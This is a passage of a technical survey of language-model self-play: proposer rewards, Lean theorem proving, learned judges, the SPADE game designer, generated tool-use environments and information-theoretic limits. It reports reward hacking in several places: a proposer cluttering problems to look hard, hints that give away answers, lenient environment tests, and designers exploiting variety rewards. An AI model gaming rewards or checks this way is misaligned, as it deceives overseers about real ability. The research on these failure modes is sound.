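The size of SPICE's advantage is less certain. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a slightly different set of tests. They ran R-Zero themselves but took SPICE's scores from another paper. SPICE led by 2.3 points on the four-billion-parameter model but by only 0.1 points on the eight-billion-parameter model.

SPICE also rewards the proposer differently, using a curve that peaks when half of the solver's answers are correct. The three formulas treat the same results quite differently:

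| Correct answers out of eight | Absolute Zero | R-Zero (counting agreement) | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When Liu and colleagues tried each reward formula inside SPICE, the average score was 44.9 with their own, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. But in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, and its accuracy fell by 2%. So the best formula seems to depend on the rest of the system.

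Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, extended self-play to models that call software tools. Their proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, and a program checks that the call uses a listed tool and values from the request. Absolute Zero and SPICE use one network as both proposer and solver, but they found that the two roles needed separate networks because training for one interfered with the other. Tool-R0 raised its starting model's score by 92.5% in relative terms and beat models trained on existing tool-use datasets.

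### Choosing what to practise

A question can have the right difficulty and a reliable answer but still teach nothing useful. Wei and colleagues therefore keep a record of why the solver fails. A second language model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer, finds where their reasoning first differs and describes the mistake in general terms. The proposer then writes new questions that test for the same mistake. This raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score to 57.4, compared with 53.8 for R-Zero, though some of the improvement may come from knowledge already in the second model.

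Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran the most thorough test of this problem. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so wrong proofs were rejected. They aimed to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate mathematics. They had removed problems that earlier provers solved easily and others that appeared false.

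Their method, *Self-Guided Self-Play*, has three roles, all of which start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees each problem that the solver has never solved and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver attempts every original problem and every new one eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
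3. A third copy, the *guide*, scores how relevant and how clean each new problem is.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time. The proposer trains to earn more reward.

The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the solver's success rate on a new problem is s, R_solve is 1 − s, but R_solve is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of that round. The guide's score, R_guide, adds up to five points for relevance to the unsolved problem, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, R_guide is zero. The proposer's reward is R_solve multiplied by R_guide, so it can't make up for a useless problem by making it harder. For example, a problem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts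 has an R_solve of 0.75. If the guide gives it four points for relevance, one for simplicity and one for having no unnecessary assumptions, its R_guide is 6 and the reward is 4.5.

The guide is never trained, and its standards came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, looked for flaws in the resulting problems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those flaws.

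After about 200 rounds, the seven-billion-parameter model had solved more of the 3,323 problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at the average problem and learned from its successes, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt had ever worked. The result shows that long self-play can make up for a model's much smaller size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the smaller model had become better at mathematics than the larger one.

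The comparison with ordinary RL, which used the same starting model without a proposer, is fairer. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved after C attempts:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which half of the total gain is reached, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher for self-play than for RL. RL never solved 1,346 of the problems in four million attempts, and self-play solved almost 10% of these in eight million. The 10% figure slightly overstates self-play's advantage, both because self-play had more attempts and because the problems were selected for RL's failure to solve them. A second run of RL would probably have solved a few by luck.

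### How the proposer goes wrong

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method to test which mattered. Without the guide's score, the proposer learned to make problems hard by cluttering them. A useful practice problem might ask for a proof that if x is greater than 2, then x² is greater than 4. A cluttered version would ask for a proof that x² is greater than 4, or x³ is less than 1, or 5x equals 7, and so on. Proving any part is enough, so the difficulty is mostly in finding the right one. The share of problems with such "or" conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original set, and conclusions became almost ten times as long.

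The version without the guide gave the solver more problems that it could learn to solve, but its fitted ceiling was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full method. That difference is small, since the fitted ceiling varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers left out random halves of the data. The better evidence for the guide is that the full method was ahead throughout training and that the proposer's problems clearly got worse without the guide.

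Showing the proposer the unsolved problems mattered more than the guide. Without either, the proposer produced many hard problems, but the solver did no better on the original set than with ordinary RL. Removing the guide alone caused only a small loss, so most of the damage must have come from the proposer no longer having the unsolved problems as a target.

The choice of RL method for the solver was just as important, because a proposer can find the learning frontier only if the solver's attempts vary. With a widely used type of method, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time, so it either always or never solved a given problem. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than the same RL method on its own.

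Freezing the proposer is a simpler way to prevent clutter, because a proposer that isn't being trained can't learn to write cluttered problems. This version did better than ordinary RL but worse than the version without the guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the frozen proposer wrote, which left it fewer useful problems to practice on.

AlphaProof also used a frozen proposer. For the hardest Olympiad problems, a fixed Gemini model wrote a huge number of variants of the target problem, and AlphaProof trained on them before producing its proof. Bailey and colleagues' experiment suggests that a proposer that learns could have helped, but AlphaProof may have had less to gain. The frozen proposer in that experiment was a small model that had to provide practice for thousands of problems over hundreds of rounds, while Gemini could probably write more varied problems and had to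 provide practice for only one target at a time.

### Questions with no checkable answer

No program can decide whether a short story or a piece of advice is good. A common substitute is a *reward model*, a neural network trained on people's preferences to score answers. If the reward model stays fixed, the solver eventually learns everything the reward model can distinguish, and the scores stop being informative. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a judge together with the proposer and solver.

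If the judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own mistakes. J-Zero instead trains it on pairs of answers and assumes that one is better because of how the two were produced. In one type of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer questions. In the other, the system splits a task into parts and the solver answers each part. The combined answer should be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

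Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. Its choices matched the labels for 88% of the first type of pair at the start and about 66% later. For the second type, they matched only 21% in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. That figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%. The first type was therefore more reliable early on and the second type later, though the judge still learned from many bad examples in the early rounds.

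A four-billion-parameter model kept improving for all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked after two. The model's average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero. With a frozen judge it reached 16.4, so training the judge accounts for a little over half of the lead over R-Zero, and using a frozen judge accounts for the rest. On questions with checkable answers, using a frozen judge accounts for most of the lead.

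J-Zero also depends on some human data, because its judge began as an existing reward model trained on preferences that people helped to collect. In the open-ended tests, language models grade the answers. J-Zero may therefore have become better at producing answers that such models rate highly, which overlap with the answers people prefer but aren't identical to them.

### New abilities or sharper ones

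A solver can improve by learning to do something new, or by doing more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%. The gain is large with a single attempt, but the original model already had an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so training mostly *sharpened* an existing ability.

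Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models with three and seven billion parameters to the models they started from. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, and the original models did better when allowed many. The researchers conclude that self-play sharpens abilities a model already has, but the original models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore showed no sign of new abilities in these small models, and no firm evidence that they had lost any.

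Chae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that self-play can't go beyond the original model. RL strengthens only answers that the model produces, so it can't teach an answer to which the model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small. In practice, the limit is whether the model will find a correct answer in a feasible number of attempts. Training on easier problems can make the steps of a long proof more likely, until the model can find the whole proof.

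Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. As the solver got closer to proving one of the original problems, it trained on more of the practice problems written for that problem. Self-play also solved more of the original problems than drawing many attempts from the starting model, which amounts to a pass@k test with a very large k. This is hard to explain by sharpening alone, at least if sharpening means only that the model more often gives answers it could already reach.

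However, the two studies measured different things. Chae and colleagues used tests that the models had not practised on, while Bailey and colleagues counted successes on the same problems that guided the training. DeepSeek's prover had also undergone a lot of RL before the experiment, which may have made its attempts less varied and therefore easier to beat. Self-play probably did enable the solver to find new proofs, but it is unclear how much better the solver became at proving other theorems.

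## Language models that write whole environments

In the experiments with Lean, a language model wrote its own practice problems, but the proof checker decided which answers were right. A model that writes a whole environment also writes the rules and the scoring, which people supplied in Go, hide-and-seek and the mazes. It can create practice for work that takes many steps, such as running an experiment or correcting a customer's order. But a mistake in its program can reward the wrong behaviour even when the program runs without errors.

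### A game in a dozen lines

A problem has a question and an answer. An environment has a starting state, rules for how actions change that state, and a score. Programmers usually write these as two functions. The *reset* function sets up a new game and returns the first observation. The *step* function takes the agent's action, updates the state, and returns a new observation, a reward and whether the game is over. This Python program is a complete environment:

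```python
import random

class GuessNumber:
    def reset(self):
        self.target = random.randint(1, 7)
        self.turns_left = 3
        return "Guess a whole number from 1 to 7. You have 3 guesses."

    def step(self, guess):
        self.turns_left -= 1
        if guess == self.target:
            return "Correct", 1, True
        reply = "Too low" if guess < self.target else "Too high"
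        return reply, 0, self.turns_left == 0
```

An agent that ignores the replies and guesses 1, 2 and 3 wins three games in seven. An agent that starts with 4 and then guesses the middle of the remaining range always wins. The score therefore rewards a strategy that isn't written in the program.

The scoring is also easy to break. If the designer had typed `<=` instead of `==`, guessing 1 would win every game. The program would still run without an error, and an RL agent would soon learn to always guess 1.

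Such a program can in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate, though in practice it is limited by how complex a program the model can write.

### Paying the designer for a useful hint

SPADE, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, trains one language model both to design games and to play them. Each round goes as follows:

1. The designer receives a document, a skill to test, such as logical deduction, and some earlier games in which hints made a large difference. It writes a new game as a Python program.
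2. The system starts the game and tries a few actions. If the program crashes, the designer gets up to five attempts to write one that works.
3. The same model reads the program and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight but forbid giving the exact answer.
4. The model then plays the game without seeing the program, 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
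5. The player learns from its games without the hint, and the designer learns from a separate reward. Both kinds of training change the same network. After four training steps, the system deletes the games and the designer writes new ones.

In one late round, the designer received a physics exercise about a heated gas. It wrote an environment set in a laboratory, where the player could heat gas in a sealed chamber, let it expand, cool it and measure its entropy.

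The designer's reward combines the benefit of the hint with a bonus for medium difficulty:

$$R = 0.4 \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ h - n)}{0.15}\right) + 0.6 \cdot d(w)$$

Here n is the player's average score without the hint, h is its average score with the hint, and w is the share of games it wins without the hint. The difference between h and n estimates regret, with the hinted player used in place of PAIRED's second learner. The difficulty term d(w) is 1 when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it falls linearly on either side, reaching 0 at 0.15 and 0.85.

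In the number game, a player that guesses 1, 2 and 3 wins 43% of games. The hint "start in the middle and halve the range" raises this to 100%, so both terms are at their maximum and the designer gets a reward of 1. Once the player has learned to halve the range by itself, it wins every game with or without the hint, so the designer gets no reward and has to write something else.

The table also includes two tasks from SPADE's training, one about audio and one about a fibre. The calculation treats the player's average score on these tasks as its share of wins.

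| Game | Without hint | With hint | Hint term | Difficulty term | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, early | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Number game, mastered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Fibre task | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Impossible game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues proved that at equilibrium the player does as well as possible in every valid environment without hints. The proof assumes that the player always reaches the best achievable score when given a hint, and that it could learn to do equally well without one.

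Real hints can break both assumptions. Suppose a program always hides a prize behind the left of two doors. A player that guesses wins half its games, and a player given the hint to try the left door wins them all. The designer earns the full reward for a game that teaches nothing of use elsewhere. The ban on giving away answers and the instruction to randomise each new game make this less likely. But in the fibre task, the hint gave the player the right sequence of tests almost outright.

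For the smaller models, with four and eight billion parameters, the measured benefit of hints was also negative for long stretches of training. The formula counts a negative benefit as zero, so the difficulty term alone must have guided the designer during those stretches. Both models still improved, which suggests that aiming for medium difficulty accounts for much of the improvement, though Liu and colleagues did not test the difficulty term on its own.

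### Results at three sizes

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 steps each. They compared SPADE with RLVE's 400 hand-built environments, whose difficulty rises as the model improves, and with a fixed set of games that the same untrained model had written in advance. They averaged scores over eight tests: two mathematics competitions, one science test, one programming test, and four groups of automatically generated puzzles.

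| Parameters | Untrained | Fixed self-written games | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE had the highest average at every size, but RLVE did better on both mathematics competitions at the two smaller sizes. With eight billion parameters, for example, RLVE's model scored 75.0 on the 2026 competition and SPADE's scored 73.1. At 30 billion parameters, the largest size, RLVE lowered the mathematics scores below those of the untrained model, while SPADE raised them slightly. RLVE's losses in mathematics account for about one point of SPADE's 5.3-point lead at that size, so SPADE's own gains don't fully explain why the lead grew so suddenly.

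About four-fifths of SPADE's gain at each model size came from the puzzles, which resemble its training games more than the other tests do. It also improved results in other subjects, though by less, with the largest model gaining 5.4 points in science and 4.1 in programming. SPADE needed extra computation to write games and to play them with hints, so runs with the same number of training steps did not use the same amount of computation.

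In a second experiment, the designer wrote simulated services such as a bank or a support desk, where the player had to use software tools to carry out a user's instructions. The largest model's average on three tests of tool use rose from 53.3 to 61.1. Its largest gain, 13.9 points, was on the test whose tasks most resembled the generated ones.

### What each part of SPADE contributed

Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system and retrained the largest model on games.

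| Version | Average on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| A different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No memory and no training for the designer | 40.5 |

They reported each version's best checkpoint on these same tests, which probably makes all the trained versions look slightly better than they are. The alternative reward measured how far the player's success in a game was from its recent average for that skill. It can reward a game the player always wins as much as one it never wins, though neither is useful for training.

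The version without memory or training for the designer did worst, ending almost ten points below where the model started. This is hard to explain, because fixed games that the same model had written in advance raised its average to 51.4. One possible reason is that the player and designer share a network, so training the player also changes the designer, even if the designer receives no reward. No version removed only the designer's training, so the experiment can't show how much that training contributed.

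The GPT-5.5 version is not a clean comparison either, because it changed the designer, kept the games fixed and left out the memory. But its result shows that a stronger designer is not enough, since GPT-5.5's games led to the same average as RLVE's hand-built environments.

### Where the variety comes from

The documents had the clearest effect. Liu and colleagues measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many really different items a collection contains. They first calculated how similar the games were to one another, then applied the formula

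$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of games. They add up to 1 and show how the games divide into groups. Suppose there are 100 games in four groups of 25 identical games, and the groups have nothing in common. Then four of the values are 0.25 and the rest are 0, so V is 4. Dividing V by the number of games gives 0.04.

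SPADE reached that value without documents and 0.68 with them. Without documents, variety peaked around step 100, at about the same time as the model's test results, and then fell. Later in that run, the designer wrote the same game about a rotating maze 41 times in a row. Over the same steps, the designer with documents wrote games about probability, volcanoes, blood and radar.

Variety stayed just as high, at 0.70, when the researchers kept the documents but removed the memory and the designer's training. So the documents determined what the games were about, while the rest of the system adjusted their difficulty. The share of games that the player won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% early in training to 31% at the end. The designer also learned to reveal less, and the share of its physics games that printed the formula the player needed fell from 25% to 5%. The programs did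 not get longer.

Much of the content in SPADE's games therefore still comes from documents written by people, which the model turns into challenges of the right difficulty. Rewarding the designer for variety instead seems less reliable. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ivison in which designers learned to exploit such rewards without producing real variety.

### Designers that do not learn

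Most systems for building environments use a fixed designer. An early one was OMNI-EPIC (2024), from a group that included Jeff Clune. A language model writes new tasks for a simulated robot as programs, and a second fixed model judges whether each task is interesting enough to keep. The second model's estimate of what people would find interesting replaces POET's numerical measure of novelty.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to build 1,000 simulated applications, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. For each application, GPT-5 first writes ten things a user might want to do. It then designs a database that makes those tasks possible, fills it with sample records, and writes the tools an agent can use and the tests that check whether the agent succeeded. If a program crashes, GPT-5 is given the error message and tries again. The average environment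 has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and costs 57 cents.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting with existing collections of tasks and having a language model infer what kind of environment each task would need. A request to reschedule a flight, for example, implies a booking system. They produced 191 environments, at about a dollar each, with about 7,000 scenarios.

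Wang and colleagues compared both sets on a model with eight billion parameters. They also trained the model in environments where GPT-5, rather than a program, generated the result of every action.

| Training environments | BFCLv3 (calling software tools) | τ²-bench (customer service) | MCP-Universe (real online tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
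| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

EnvScaler's low score on BFCLv3 came mainly from simpler requests. On tasks with several turns, the two sets tied at 45.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler did well on the customer service test because its source tasks overlapped with it. However, on another test, Song and colleagues found that training on the half of their environments least similar to the test worked about as well as training on the most similar half.

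These systems build environments without information about what the model is bad at. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's failures. (It is unrelated to *TRACED*, which selects mazes and courses.) The model first attempts tasks in the environment where it will later work. A second language model compares the successful and failed attempts and lists the abilities that seem to be missing. TRACE keeps an ability only if it was missing in at least 10% of all failures, and at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes. Suppose the model didn't check a refund's conditions in 50% of the failed attempts that required this check, and in 40% of the successful ones. TRACE would drop this ability because the gap is only ten points.

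It then builds one environment for each missing ability, using the same tools and data formats as the original. The model learns each ability in a separate small add-on to its network, and another component learns which add-on to use at each moment. With four add-ons, a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench rose from 32.9% to 48.2%. It rose to 38.4% when the model trained on Agent World Model's environments instead, and to 37.8% when it practised directly on the target tasks.

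TRACE had an advantage over Agent World Model here because it designed its practice for these tasks, while Wang and colleagues did not target any particular test. The comparison with direct practice is more informative. An agent may fail a customer-service task for several reasons at once, and a single final score doesn't show which. An environment that tests one ability makes the cause much clearer.

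For tool use, a designer that learns has not clearly outperformed these fixed ones. SPADE's eight-billion-parameter model scored 69.0 on ACEBench's agent tasks, while EnvScaler's model of the same size scored 72.5. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, SPADE's model scored 41.8 and EnvScaler's scored 41.9. The two teams used different training methods and slightly different versions of the tests, so these differences don't show which design is better.

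AI companies also build environments automatically. According to Wang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used such a system to create thousands of environments for its V3.2 model. Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory described a similar system, but used the environments to collect examples for the model to imitate rather than for RL. Neither company released its system or the environments. DeepSeek's use of the method shows that it has moved beyond academic experiments, but doesn't show how much the method improved V3.2.

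### When the test does not match the task

Late in SPADE's training, the designer wrote a support-desk environment whose first instruction was to find all new high-priority tickets. The test for this step only counted those tickets in the database. Searching doesn't change the count, so the result was the same whether or not the player had searched. In a banking environment, the user asked to pay a bill from a particular account, but the test checked only that the bill had been paid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss errors like the one in the banking environment.

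Such errors are common. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 inspect 100 of their environments, and it found bugs in 74%. The researchers examined the bugs themselves and traced 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. But according to GPT-5.1, bugs made only 14% of the tasks impossible to complete, compared with 57% for EnvScaler. Song and colleagues reported high scores when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated their environments, but they were checking whether each tool worked as described, and a tool can do that without being enough for the task.

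EnvScaler checks its own environments with two language models. One calls the tools, sometimes with deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the tool's code and checks whether the result and the changes to the data are correct. After 100 calls, the system keeps the environment if at least 85% of the results were right. This testing accounts for about three-quarters of the cost of an environment.

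EnvScaler scores an agent by the final state of the data, so the agent can take steps in any order and use any tools. It splits each task into conditions and writes a small test for each, and the reward is the share of tests passed. If an agent cancels an order and issues the refund but forgets to update the stock, it passes two tests out of three and earns 0.67.

Wang and colleagues found that code tests were too brittle on their own, because an unexpected fault in the environment could make a correct solution look wrong. They had GPT-5 make the final decision based on the agent's actions and a comparison of the database before and after. On BFCLv3, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 when trained with code tests alone, 55.5 with a language model's judgment alone and 65.9 with both. The judge isn't perfectly reliable either, as GPT-5.1's verdict changed about 9% of the time when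 it judged the same attempts repeatedly.

Impossible tasks are another problem for a fixed set of environments, because they look the same as hard ones. Between 24% and 28% of the Agent World Model tasks used in training remained unsolved throughout training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some may be broken. Rewarding a designer for medium difficulty discourages impossible tasks, though the designer can still produce tasks with tests that are too lenient.

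People can find some errors by playing the games. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro short descriptions and had it write 24 games modelled on Atari and Procgen. An automatic check runs each game twice with the same random actions and requires identical results. All the games passed at the first attempt, but the check doesn't test whether a game plays as its author intended. Because the games run in a web browser, a person can play one, describe any problems in ordinary language and have the model fix them. The same method produces variants, such as a version of Breakout with three balls. Human testing is practical for 24 games, but much less so for the thousands that SPADE generates in a single run.

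### Worlds without a program

Li and colleagues distinguish environments written as rules, usually in code, from *neural* environments, where a trained network predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The prediction may be text, an image or, as in MuZero, a list of numbers. A network trained on video can show a forest in the wind without anyone programming the trees. But it has no database of where everything is, so an object behind the agent stays in place only if the network retains its position.

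Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a neural network that generates a scene as images from a written description. A person or an agent can move through the scene in real time. When DeepMind announced it in August 2025, scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes, and the system retained details for about one minute after they went out of view. An agent could therefore practise short tasks in such a scene, such as finding a door, but not tasks that take hours.

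SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent based on Gemini, has acted in scenes generated by Genie 3. It improves by practising tasks that a second model sets, while a third scores its attempts. Liu and colleagues report that it acquired new skills in unfamiliar worlds, including generated ones. DeepMind used separate models to create the world, set the tasks, act and give the reward, whereas SPADE uses one network to write the game and play it. Scoring is also harder in a world made of images, because a reward model has to infer from the images facts that a program could look up in a coded game, such as whether a door is open.

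The comparison with GPT-5 as a simulator suggests that consistency matters for training. The agents had the same tasks and tools in both kinds of environment, but on average they learned more when a real database determined the results. This doesn't rule out neural environments for robots or driving, where nobody can write down all the rules. Li and colleagues expect future systems to combine the two, with code for the parts that must be exact. They also point out that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but few for checking whether it is varied, complex or realistic enough.

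### What people still supply

None of these systems starts from nothing. The table shows what people provided for each, and which parts a language model now writes.

| System | Starting material from people | How it checks environments | Who decides whether the agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 15,000 documents, six skills and detailed templates | Trial runs, plus a language model's review for tool use | Code written by the designer |
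| Agent World Model | 100 website names | Trial runs with automatic corrections | GPT-5, helped by code it wrote |
| EnvScaler | Existing collections of tasks | Two language models and a pass mark of 85% | Code written by a language model |
| TRACE | The target environment and its scoring | Rules for building an environment around one ability | Code written by a language model |
| PlayTrain | A short description of each game | A repeat run and human players | Code written by a language model |

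SPADE's templates draw on a good deal of human experience. They include instructions to the designer that random guessing should succeed less than 1% of the time, that a player should need at least three steps of reasoning, and that good play should win a longer game in 10 to 15 turns. One template has a complete trading game as an example. The template for tool use describes at length how tests go wrong, for instance when a condition is already true before the player acts.

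SPADE's results also depend on the skills people chose. They gave its designer six broad categories, including spatial reasoning and cause and effect, and limiting it to two removed more than half of the gain from training. The designer can invent new games within a category, but it can't add new categories.

People also wrote or chose the final tests in all these experiments. SPADE's designer can make its games harder and write their scoring rules, but Liu and colleagues used outside tests of mathematics, science and programming to check whether the player had learned anything beyond the games.

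## What a closed loop can and cannot learn

The systems that write their own problems and games still use material from people, such as SPADE's documents or a model that has already trained on human text. Perhaps they have to, because a system that trains only on its own output seems to have no way of gaining information. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, appears to confirm this. It concerns an unknown fact W, data X that reveals something about W, and anything Y that a computer works out from X alone:

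$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and a note gives the first two digits, which cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 100. A computer can turn the note into a million practice exercises, but none will narrow down the last two digits.

A similar result holds for Kolmogorov complexity, where the information a program can add to its input is limited to roughly the program's own length. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method both fit in a short program, so by this measure the trained network contains hardly any information. Yet it plays superhuman chess and takes megabytes to store. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the standard measures miss what AlphaZero learned because they don't account for the computation needed to produce it.

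### Information for a learner with limited computing power

The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them, and so would learn nothing new by watching a strong player. For anyone else, good play is hidden almost as well as the code of the safe, except that computation can uncover it.

To measure what a limited learner can gain, Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity*. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

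$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits still needed to record the data using the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program with the smallest total, and it represents the structure the learner can find. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner.

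A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives each side a probability of one half. A million alternating zeros and ones also have almost none, because a very short program predicts them perfectly. Records of chess games have more. If adding 10,000 bits of chess knowledge to the program saves 50,000 bits in recording the games, the total is shorter, so the longer program is better and the epiplexity rises by 10,000 bits. For a neural network, a rough estimate is the area between its training loss curve and its final loss, which is large when the network keeps learning for a long time.

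Finzi and colleagues tested this on *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and its two neighbours' states. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, using three rules that are about equally simple to write down. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively random to them. On rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, they kept improving as training continued. So computation created something to learn in one case out of three, and a proposer that selected only for difficulty would have picked rule 30.

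A model can also learn more than the writer of its data had to know. Finzi and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's example of a model that has to predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story. The writer may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, but the model has to reason from the clues to the murderer.

Even the order of the data matters. In another experiment, models were trained on records of chess games with either the moves first or the final board first. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the moves from the final board is much harder than the reverse. The board-first models learned more structure, as measured by epiplexity. After further training, they were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position, though no better at solving chess puzzles. As Finzi and colleagues emphasise, epiplexity measures how much structure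 a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

Computation can create something to learn, but a closed loop also has to find it. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sets out three conditions for this. He imagines an agent inside a system that receives nothing from outside, while an observer measures the agent's performance but can't intervene. The agent can master any ability the observer cares about if

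- its *feedback* is informative enough and agrees with the observer's judgment
- its experience has enough *coverage*, meaning that it stays varied enough to include whatever the observer cares about
- it has enough *scale*, meaning memory and computing power.

Schaul expects scale to become less of a problem as computing power grows, but not feedback or coverage. Feedback is the more troublesome of the two because the loop can't repair it. Reinforcement learning corrects behaviour that earns too little reward, but if the reward is wrong, the agent gets better at earning the wrong reward. Even good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, since an agent may never try the behaviour that would earn the most.

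Schaul's example is a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It contains an agent, a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a list of lemmas that starts empty. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on the first list, and it can add its own lemmas to the second. Over time it may find increasingly useful lemmas until it can prove the hypothesis. Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because the checker is reliable.

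For subjects outside mathematics, Schaul suggests having the agent play many narrow language games with reliable scores, because a single score for everything would be very hard to get right. The agent could eventually write new games for itself, much as SPADE's designer does. Something would then have to judge which games are worth playing, and he leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress would be reliable enough.

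Later measurements suggest that both feedback and coverage are obstacles. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The models preferred the right answer 36 to 54% of the time, and 64 to 84% when given explicit criteria. To study coverage, the researchers had models write 1,000 requests each without any examples. GPT-5.5's requests had a Vendi score of 11.1, which means they were roughly as varied as 11 completely different requests. The best method of using existing examples raised the score to 29.1. Two mathematics models that trained on their own answers also stopped improving much after three rounds.

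*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that systems improve most where the check on their work is strongest. It ranks proof checkers highest and a model's evaluation of its own work lowest. The ranking is an interpretation of a very young literature and not a controlled comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the check's quality from that of the kind of task.

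### A filter on the tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested one simple check in a controlled comparison. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model to write short Python programs and predict their output, much as Absolute Zero does. They varied the rewards and, separately, the filter on the programs used to train the solver. This filter, like Absolute Zero's, admits only programs that run without an error and give the same output twice.

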